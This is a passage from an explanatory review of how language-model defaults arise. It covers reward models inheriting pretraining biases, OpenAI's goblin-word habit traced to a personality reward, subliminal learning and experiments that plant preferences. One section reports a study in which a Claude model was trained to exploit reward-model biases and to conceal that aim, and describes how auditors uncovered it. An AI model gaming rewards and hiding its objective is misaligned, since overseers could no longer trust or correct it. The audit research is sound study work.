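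Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. If names of groups appear mostly in the answers that raters reject, a reward model can learn to penalise the names themselves. A language model trained on such scores might then avoid these groups when it picks an example or invents a character. The study did not train a language model to test this. Users could easily miss such a default, because they would have to notice that some groups were missing.

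### Love and freedom in the base models

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes how developers usually build a reward model. They take a tuned language model and replace its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that produces a single number. They then train the result on preference data. The other layers keep their weights at first, so the reward model starts with whatever associations the language model had learned.

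Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether those associations affect the scores. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, 27 positive and 27 negative. Each set combined three adjectives, such as "best" in the positive set and "worst" in the negative, with three endings, such as "ever" or "in the world", and three ways of asking for one word.

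The researchers grouped the answers using a dictionary that psychologists had built for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals and independence, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For the negative questions, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that merely favored certain words would have ranked them highly for both kinds of question.

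The difference has a Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43, usually considered a medium effect. Cohen's d divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread within a group. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked Llama-based ranking of agency words would beat a Gemma-based one about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

The difference is also relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their top tokens. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. "Llama prefers freedom" is a fair summary of one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, but not of the family.

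Size could explain part of the contrast, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. To look for an earlier source, Christian and colleagues computed the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns. Both the base and tuned versions showed the same split between agency and communion, so the split existed before post-training and before anyone built a reward model from these language models.

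### A weighted implicit reward

The researchers then looked, without using a dictionary, for the words that most distinguish the two families. They treated Llama as if it were Gemma after training on a reward, and used this implicit reward to rank tokens. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, they ranked it by the log-ratio $\log(q/p)$.

The raw log-ratio is a poor guide to the differences that users would see. Most tokens in a vocabulary are almost impossible as answers, and two tiny probabilities can easily differ by a factor of 100,000. The top of the list then fills with fragments that neither model would ever write. To prevent this, Christian and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

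$$S=\frac{p+q}{2}\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

The following invented figures show the effect:

| Token | Gemma, $p$ | Llama, $q$ | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.1 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 11.5 | 0.0000006 |

The code fragment would rank as the most important difference between the models by raw log-ratio, but weighting almost eliminates it. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, so the ranking doesn't depend on which one is the starting point. The score also recovered words that the researchers had trained a copy of Gemma to favour.

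The drawback of the weighting is that the score is no longer a reward. The log-ratios in the table imply that the reward for "Freedom" was higher than the reward for "Love" by 4.1 times the KL weight, and this can't be read off the weighted scores. The weighted scores are better understood as a measure of how much each token contributes to the visible difference between two models.

For the original question, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest score was for the pair of asterisks that starts bold text. Gemma often writes these before its answer, so some of its probability for "Love" may come after them, where a score for the first token misses it. Llama also favoured "Har", which could be the start of "Harmony", a communion word. One-token scores can therefore misstate the difference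 in either direction.

The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of three tuned Gemma 2 models with seven tuned Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The split is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of two small models. But the pairings reuse the same ten models and the same question, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent tests.

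### How much preference data removes

The public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so for a cleaner test Christian and colleagues trained their own from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same settings and data. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved each model and used it to score its whole vocabulary.

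With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, and training then narrowed it. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained at the end.

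The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A large developer could obtain that many, so this inherited difference isn't permanent.

The results were less reassuring for the reward models that the researchers trained from Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap with the others didn't narrow at all with the Skywork data, and it was still there after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. The public GRM models also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developer had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also preserve its preferences.

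Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about larger training runs. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited difference. They also fixed the random seeds, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary by chance.

The paper's title attributes the biases to pretraining, although every reward model in these runs started from a tuned model. The base models show the same split, so pretraining is the likely origin, but Google's and Meta's post-training could have strengthened or weakened the split.

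### Two routes from pretraining to a default

A preference from pretraining can reach a finished assistant in two ways. The assistant starts reinforcement learning with its own base model's habits, and it may also learn from a reward model that has inherited habits from a base model. Suppose the inherited part of the reward is proportional to a log-probability:

$$r(y)=u(y)+\lambda\log\pi_{R}(y)$$

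Here $u(y)$ is the answer's quality, $\pi_R$ is the language model that the developer turned into the reward model, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the inheritance. If $\pi_0$ is the assistant before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ is the KL weight, equally good answers end up with

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\pi_R(y)^{\lambda/\beta}$$

If the developer used the same language model for both purposes, this becomes $\pi_0(y)^{1+\lambda/\beta}$, the same power law that typicality bias produces. So even if raters have no preference for familiar text, the trained model could still give extra probability to the answers that were already most likely under its base model. The logarithmic form is an assumption, and nobody has measured $\lambda$, but the example shows why pretraining and the reward model are not always separate explanations.

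It also weakens one test for distinguishing between explanations of a default. If a reward model gives its highest score to the base model's favourite, the raters may have preferred familiar text, or the reward model may have inherited the preference. Training two reward models on the same comparisons, but from different base models, would help to distinguish these, because a preference that came from the raters should appear in both. The HelpSteer evidence for typicality bias doesn't have this problem, because it came from the ratings.

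The scores from the two GRM models show how much the choice of reward model could matter. The Llama-based one scored "Freedom" 0.59 above "Love", while the Gemma-based one scored "Love" at least 0.42 above "Freedom". With a KL weight of 0.1, training against the first would multiply the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by about 380, and training against the second would multiply the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" by at least 68. A language model that was initially equally likely to give either answer would come to favor "Freedom" with the first and "Love" with the second, even though both reward models learned from the same comparisons. These effects are calculated from published scores, and nobody has reported doing the training.

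Experimental evidence suggests that preferences can reach an assistant through its own starting weights. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two sets of feedback, with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. At intervals during training, they asked the models what a person should say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much importance each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

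Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with both sets of feedback and both methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two models never fully converged. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so differences between reward models can't explain the gap between Qwen and Llama in those runs.

PPO did, however, bring the models closer together on one measure, which was how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wanted to seem. All four PPO runs ended near 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas after DPO, Qwen was close to 1 and Llama was more balanced. A shared reward model may override some of a base model's tendencies and leave others in place. The study measured politeness, so it isn't direct evidence about favourite words or numbers.

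### From one-word scores to real assistants

Reward models normally score whole replies, so a word's score on its own may not carry over to full text, and testing single words can even give the wrong direction for a bias. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) reports that reward models scored words found only in African American Vernacular English above words found only in Standard American English when each word stood alone. But in full passages of reasoning, they often penalised the dialect, depending on the task and the model.

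Hedging may be another case. In the one-word test, "disputed" and "opinion" were among the top four answers for Skywork's Llama-based model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of them newer ones from Skywork, on full-sentence answers to factual questions. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when the same answer came with an expression of doubt. The two results don't contradict each other, because the one-word test asked about the greatest thing ever, which is a matter of opinion. But the first result doesn't show that reward models score hedging highly in general.

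Christian and colleagues also looked beyond single tokens, using a search method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring longer answers were again about love and life, but many were ungrammatical strings with stray formatting marks and emoji. The search can find high-scoring text that no assistant would be likely to write.

Reward models probably inherit more than preferences for single words. Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score depending on how closely its style resembles that of particular language models. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. An assistant's phrasing could therefore slightly raise its score when the reward model is built on a related language model.

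All of this evidence comes from open reward models, and the ones in the two token studies were built on language models from 2024. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the reward models behind their assistants private, so only the developer can compare an assistant's habits with the rewards that shaped them, as OpenAI has done for one of its models. Neither token study traced a deployed assistant's default to a reward model's scores.

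Neither study asked for a random number or a character's name, although scoring the integers from 1 to 30 would take only about thirty runs.

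## A developer's investigation of its own reward signal

OpenAI's models had a habit of describing things as goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Such a choice of metaphor is underdetermined, since a playful name for a software bug could just as well be "gnome" or "poltergeist". In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI compares the habit with the rewards used to train the models and traces the words to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

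*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. By that definition, mentioning a goblin is not a tic in a fantasy story but probably is in an explanation of tax law.

### From user complaints to one personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the release and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been very rare.

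Models before GPT-5.1 also used the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "gremlin" in a GPT-4o chat from November 2024 and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025. The blogger suspects the words came from casual writing on sites such as Tumblr, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. One person's chats are weak evidence of how common the words were, but if the models already used them occasionally, a reward only had to make them more frequent.

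The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a system prompt that asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

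OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread the words more evenly. That seems right, but the concentration alone doesn't show that a reward caused it. A prompt for playful language could produce more mentions of goblins by itself, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

### Which reward favoured the words

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine rollouts, the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Codex compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

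OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would have favoured the words. If the datasets were independent and the reward had no lean either way, 16 or more would favour the words only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, luck would be even less likely to explain the result. OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from others, and if it had checked 50 unrelated rewards, at least one would show such a result by luck almost half the time. But the company already suspected its personality training, so luck is not a very convincing explanation.

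A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI has not published the size of the lead. The 76.2% figure counts any lead, however small. By the ratio formula for reward training, the effect on the model depends on the size of the lead relative to the KL weight, which OpenAI has not published either.

It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or a playful tone, since answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. Even if the reward favoured only the tone, training would still have strengthened the word, because reinforcement learning tends to make all the tokens in a high-scoring answer more likely. OpenAI could have separated the two by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a reward for tone could go on to promote other playful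 words.

Even so, no other study in this literature links a reward to a habit so directly.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses written without it. To find out why, the company tracked mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" during training in samples with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both sets.

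Two rates can rise by the same proportion and still be far apart. If the words appeared in 1% of Nerdy samples and 0.01% of the others, and both rates tripled, they would reach 3% and 0.03%. Most people who didn't use Nerdy would still rarely see the words.

A habit can spread like this because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others, unless training teaches the model to treat those prompts differently. The Nerdy reward couldn't do that because it never scored the ordinary answers.

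Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) presents this transfer as an OpenAI finding. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" it, and that caution is justified because another reward in the same training run could have favoured playful answers in general and raised both rates. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged. It reports no such run, so the evidence is an association within training.

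A controlled experiment gives some support to the idea of transfer. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad behaviour to prompts that contained a special "quarantine" marker. It reports that the behaviour often appeared when the researchers replaced the marker with ordinary synonyms, or even when they negated the instruction that contained it. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Those prompts still resembled the original condition, however, whereas the goblins turned up in ordinary conversations.

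OpenAI's case is good evidence that training can amplify something nobody meant to reward. The forum essay *the goblins are the paperclips* goes further and calls it the cleanest evidence for the mechanics behind Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns every available resource into them. That claim is too strong without a retraining run, and overusing a word is very different from pursuing a goal.

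### From rewarded answers to fine-tuning examples

OpenAI also searched the SFT data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It proposes that a feedback loop could have put them there. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the words, so the words become more common in rollouts. When developers reuse rollouts as SFT examples, the next model learns the words by imitation and already uses them more often when reinforcement learning starts.

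A simple formula shows when such a loop would grow. Let $s_n$ be the share of model $n$'s answers that contain the word after SFT, and let $m$ be the factor by which reinforcement learning then multiplies that share. A fraction $f$ of the next model's SFT examples are rollouts from model $n$, and the word appears in a share $b$ of the other examples. If each model reproduces the rate in its examples,

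$$s_{n+1}=f\,m\,s_n+(1-f)\,b$$

Suppose the reward triples the word's rate and the other examples contain it once in 10,000. These invented figures give the following rates after SFT, per 10,000 answers:

| Rollouts in SFT data | Reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Kept | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | Kept | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 50% | Removed before model 3's reinforcement learning | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

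If $f \times m$ is above 1, as in the second row, the rate keeps growing while the word is rare. Otherwise it levels off, as it does at 2 in the first row. In the last row, the reward is gone, but model 4 still starts at more than twice the original rate because the habit remains in the examples.

This could explain why goblins kept appearing after the Nerdy personality was gone. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Imitation of past answers doesn't fully explain that increase, because training on a mixture of GPT-5.4's answers and text with fewer goblins should have lowered the rate. The reward may still have been active, since OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

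Another possibility is that Nerdy answers entered the SFT data without the Nerdy prompt, which would have taught the model to write that way for everyone. Nerdy responses used the word 78 times as often as ordinary ones, so replacing 1% of ordinary examples with Nerdy ones would raise the word's rate by about 77%.

OpenAI hasn't said whether either of these happened. The loop is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report how many SFT examples contained creature words or how many of those came from rollouts.

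### Removing the reward and banning the words

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking then used fewer creature words, which OpenAI attributes to that decision. The company also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered training data that contained them. By then, its researchers had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but had found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

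Northeastern University (2026) describes the retirement of Nerdy as a quick fix and quotes a researcher, Riedl, who expects similar habits to keep slipping through. OpenAI also changed the reward and the training data, which goes deeper than a quick fix but may still be incomplete. Olmo 3 became more likely to give in to users after training on examples that rarely showed that behavior, and a filter for creature words could likewise miss examples that teach a whimsical style. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

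Neither change came in time for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt Codex gives the model, forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Financial Radars' *OpenAI Chases Goblins, Gremlins From Answers*, one reason for the instruction was that agents running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" as a casual word for "thing". The instruction discourages the words without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

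### What the outputs alone could show

Outsiders found the instruction in a public file before OpenAI explained it. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins* notes that the prompts for earlier models in the same file have no such rule, so readers could reasonably infer that GPT-5.5 had a habit OpenAI wanted to suppress. Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, then plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words and confirmed that the use had risen.

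The cause was harder to guess. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt to test such ideas with one-word questions. Its author asked each model ten times for a creature starting with G, and ten times for its favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Without a system prompt, the models answered "goblin" this many times:

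| Model | Creature starting with G | Favourite word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The author took this as evidence against RLHF as the cause and leaned towards the idea that coding personas brought out the habit. OpenAI later pointed to a reward, although it didn't mention human raters. The questions had tested which creature a model names when asked, which need not be the one it overuses in metaphors. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time.

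The author also asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, and goblins appeared in only two of 50 answers. Ten answers per model are too few to find a rare habit. If a word appears in one answer in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Outsiders could have learned more by sending the same few thousand ordinary requests to ChatGPT with each personality. That would probably have revealed the concentration in Nerdy, but not whether the prompt or a reward caused it. Only OpenAI could examine the rewards, rollouts and SFT data.

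In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool that finds unintended behaviour and another that traces it to particular post-training data. The first works from the outside, so it can be used on closed models such as GPT-5.1. Outsiders can use the second only when the data are public, as they are for Tulu 3. They argue that each post-training dataset can teach accidental patterns along with the intended ones, as OpenAI's training for the Nerdy personality seems to have done.

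OpenAI was also lucky that the habit involved such an odd word. Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that personality training could just as easily spread a habit of humour or argument, which nobody could find by searching for a word.

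## Experiments that plant or alter a preference

Most studies of defaults start with a habit and try to infer its cause, but they can rarely confirm the answer. An experimenter can instead give a model a preference and check whether it appears in the model's free choices. If a method for finding causes misses one the experimenter planted, it would probably miss an unknown one too.

Some experiments plant the preference through training. Others keep the weights fixed and change the model's internal activity while it answers. These experiments show what a choice depends on, but not how training produced it.

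### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt about how much it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy never saw the system prompt or the word "owl".

They then asked the student for its favourite animal in one word, using 50 different wordings. It answered "owl" about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on number lists written without the owl prompt had no such effect. Results were similar for several other animals and trees.

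The preference generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share their starting weights, could pass it to each other. It also didn't pass when the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them. The lists therefore don't seem to contain information about owls that any model could detect.

A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why shared weights matter. Let $d$ be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let $J$ describe how the outputs for the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $Jd$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

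$$s=\eta J^{\top}Jd$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. To see whether the step moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

$$d\cdot s=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's weights. The calculation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about, so imitating the teacher's numbers can also bring the student's answers about animals closer to the teacher's. If the two models started from different weights, $d$ would be large and the approximation would fail.

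The proof covers a single small step and a teacher whose weights differ slightly from the student's. The owl teacher had the same weights as the student but a different prompt, so the proof makes the result less surprising but does not fully explain it.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, that the effect is fragile. They traced most of it to a small share of the tokens, those where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Most of the effect disappeared when they left those tokens out of the training. Paraphrasing the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

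These limits make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for a default that spreads between companies' models, though they don't rule out other hidden routes. Olmo 3 became more likely to give in to users after training on answers by two Qwen models, whose starting weights differ from its own, but those were ordinary answers with plenty of style to copy.

The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on text from an earlier version with the same base model. OpenAI removed examples with creature words from its training data after it found the goblin habit. If the remaining examples came from a model with the habit, and both that model and the next one started from the same weights, the filter might not have removed all of the habit's influence.

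### Ten words about authority

Researchers can also plant a preference to test the scores they use to compare two models. Christian and colleagues trained a copy of the tuned Gemma 2 2B to favour ten words: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 versions of the question about the greatest thing ever and repeated the resulting 360 examples 50 times. The altered model then answered nine new versions of the question with words from the list.

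Asking the question was therefore enough to expose the change, but each answer showed only one of the ten words. The researchers wanted a score that would rank all ten words at the top of the vocabulary when they compared the altered model with the original. They tried eight scores, including the weighted implicit-reward score they later used to compare Gemma with Llama.

The following invented figures show why the choice of score matters. In the last three columns, the log-ratio is multiplied by the token's probability before training, its probability after training, or the average of the two:

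| Token | Before | After | Log-ratio | Weighted by before | Weighted by after | Weighted by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.00009 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Love | 0.6 | 0.001 | −6.4 | −3.8 | −0.006 | −1.9 |
| A code fragment | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 11.5 | 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |

The plain log-ratio again ranks the code fragment first. Weighting by the earlier probability almost hides the increase in "Obedience", because the original model hardly ever said that word. Weighting by the later probability shows the increase but almost hides the loss of "Love". Weighting by the average of the two probabilities shows both changes.

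In the experiment, four scores ranked all ten words in their top ten when the question used the same chat template as the training examples. The four were a score weighted by the later probability, a score weighted by the average, a log-ratio that treats very small probabilities as equal, and a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Without a matching template, the first two did equally well and the other two did worse.

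*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* says that the average-weighted score beat all the others, but it only tied for first in the test without a matching template. The researchers preferred it for its symmetry.

This was an easy test, because the training examples and the test questions were nearly the same. It doesn't show that the score would detect a preference planted by training on some other kind of text. The owl experiment is a harder test in that respect, since the training text was about numbers and the test question was about animals.

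### A name that nobody meant to plant

Experimenters sometimes plant more than they intend. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to teach them false facts, using invented documents written by Claude models. One set of documents recommends baking cakes at 450°F, and another describes a unanimous vote to approve a drug. The other researchers had fine-tuned each of four models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, separately on five sets, which produced 20 fine-tuned models.

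The researchers designed Contrastive Decoding Diffing to find out what a model learned without knowing the subject beforehand. They leave out the chat template and start the text with "The", "In", "A", "It" or nothing, so almost any continuation would do.

The method then exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. At each step it picks the next token with probability

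$$p(x)\propto p_{\text{ft}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model's probability, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ is usually 1. The ratio in brackets is the one whose logarithm gives the implicit reward, so the method in effect applies the fine-tuning a second time.

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "Elena" a 10% probability and "Sarah" 20% after "Dr.", while the original model gave them 1% and 20%. The formula multiplies Elena's probability by 10 and Sarah's by 1, so Elena goes from half as likely as Sarah to five times as likely. A cut-off excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the fine-tuned model, because the ratio could otherwise promote nonsense.

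For each fine-tuned model, the researchers generated 50 texts, had one language model summarise them, and had another grade the summary. In 16 of the 20 cases, the average grade was at least 4 out of 5. A grade of 4 requires the summary to include at least two specific facts from the training documents. An earlier method that needs access to the model's internal states averaged 2.42 and usually recovered only the general subject.

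The texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was not part of the planted facts. She was a cake researcher in one set of texts, an expert on a drug in another and a materials scientist in a third. Claude had apparently used its default name for an expert whatever the subject. This led Brzozowski and Chung to study the default names that later Claude versions use.

Because the training documents were available, the researchers could check where the name came from:

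| Subject of the documents | Documents naming her | Recovered texts naming her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For the first four subjects, this is strong evidence that one model's default passed through training documents into other models. Brzozowski and colleagues call the rates broadly proportional, but that overstates the fit. The name was more common in the documents about concrete than in those about Kansas, yet in the recovered texts it was about half as common for concrete as for Kansas. A planted scientist, Marina Castelletti, appears in 98.9% of the concrete documents, and her name may have displaced the default one.

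The cake result doesn't fit at all. The researchers suggest that a different version of Claude may have added the name in a later rewriting step, whose output their count didn't cover. They can't check this with the published files. Whatever the reason, someone with only those documents would have concluded that the documents couldn't have caused the habit. The searches for lighthouses in Olmo's training data could have the same weakness if they missed some of that data.

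Comparing a model with its original helped most for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. With the default cut-off, its average grade was 1.82 when the researchers sampled from it alone and 3.49 when they also used the original. Without the cut-off, the grades were 3.13 and 3.96, so the cut-off accounted for some of the gap. These grades cover the planted facts and not the name, but they suggest that ordinary sampling can miss content that a comparison would find.

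The method also worked on a small Llama model fine-tuned on real reasoning exercises, where it recovered question templates word for word. It was less good at detecting whether the exercises had included written reasoning, succeeding in only two of five cases. It needs both models' full probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial assistant that doesn't provide them.

### A hidden objective

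In the experiments above, the planted preference is a favourite word or name. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a reason for many different choices. They first trained a Claude model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as preferences for recipes that contain chocolate, poems that refer to themselves, and Python code with an unusual style of variable name.

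The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to avoid admitting this when asked. It also began to exploit biases that it had only read about. A model that had learned a list of habits would not be expected to add chocolate unless its training examples had included it. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a more general aim, to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly.

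Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Between them they used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and didn't find the objective.

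The objective affected ordinary users through the model's free choices. A request for a recipe leaves the ingredients open, so the model can add chocolate without disobeying. A careful reader would notice chocolate in a savoury dish, but nobody would notice it in a cake. To detect the pattern there, an auditor would have to compare many recipes with another model's.

An auditor who found the chocolate still couldn't explain it. It could have come from a fondness for desserts in the training text, and nothing in a recipe connects it with the variable names in a program. The documents about reward models link these details. Once an auditor has the documents, the details become good evidence, because each one matches a bias on the list.

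In a later test, the researchers also got useful answers by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had been trained not to reveal its aim in the assistant's replies, but the text it wrote as the user revealed more about the supposed biases. Contrastive Decoding Diffing gets around the same kind of training by leaving out the chat template. A default that is hard to explain from an assistant's replies may therefore be easier to trace in text the model writes outside that role.

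### Silencing one neuron

Researchers can also change what a model picks without further training. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, searched Qwen3-4B for neurons that affect which number it picks. A neuron is a single value that the model computes in one of its layers. It controls how strongly the model adds a fixed pattern to its internal state, and silencing it means setting it to zero.

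The researchers chose the neuron that, when silenced, most increased the probability of the model picking 17 from the numbers 1 to 40. Silencing it raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% across 16 new wordings of the request, with 32 replies to each. In two related models, silencing one neuron raised the share from 0% to 69% and from 15% to 95%, respectively. Silencing any of 100 randomly chosen neurons of similar output strength barely changed the probability of 17.

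In Qwen3-4B, this neuron's usual activity seems to favour numbers that begin with 2 or 3 over those that begin with 1. Silencing it removes that advantage, and the rest of the model then favours 17. The neuron is not for or against 17 in general. In a separate comparison of twelve wordings, silencing it raised 17 relative to 15 every time the range was 1 to 40, and lowered it every time the range was 1 to 30.

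A trivial change to the format can have a similarly large effect. Across six questions asking for a number from 1 to 30, the average probability of 17 was 28% in the ordinary chat format and 85% with an empty block added where the model's reasoning would go.

### Turning 17 into 15

Huang and Liu also followed a smaller edit of the same neuron from one digit to the next. The request was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." The edit worked like this:

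1. Just before the model writes its answer, the neuron has a value of −9.86. The researchers add 1.82 to it.
2. The model writes the digit 1, as it would have done without the edit.
3. The researchers stop the edit before the model processes that digit.
4. The model chooses the next digit. Without the edit, 7 is about 1.5 times as likely as 5. After the edit, 5 is slightly more likely than 7.
5. The model writes 5, so the answer is 15 instead of 17.

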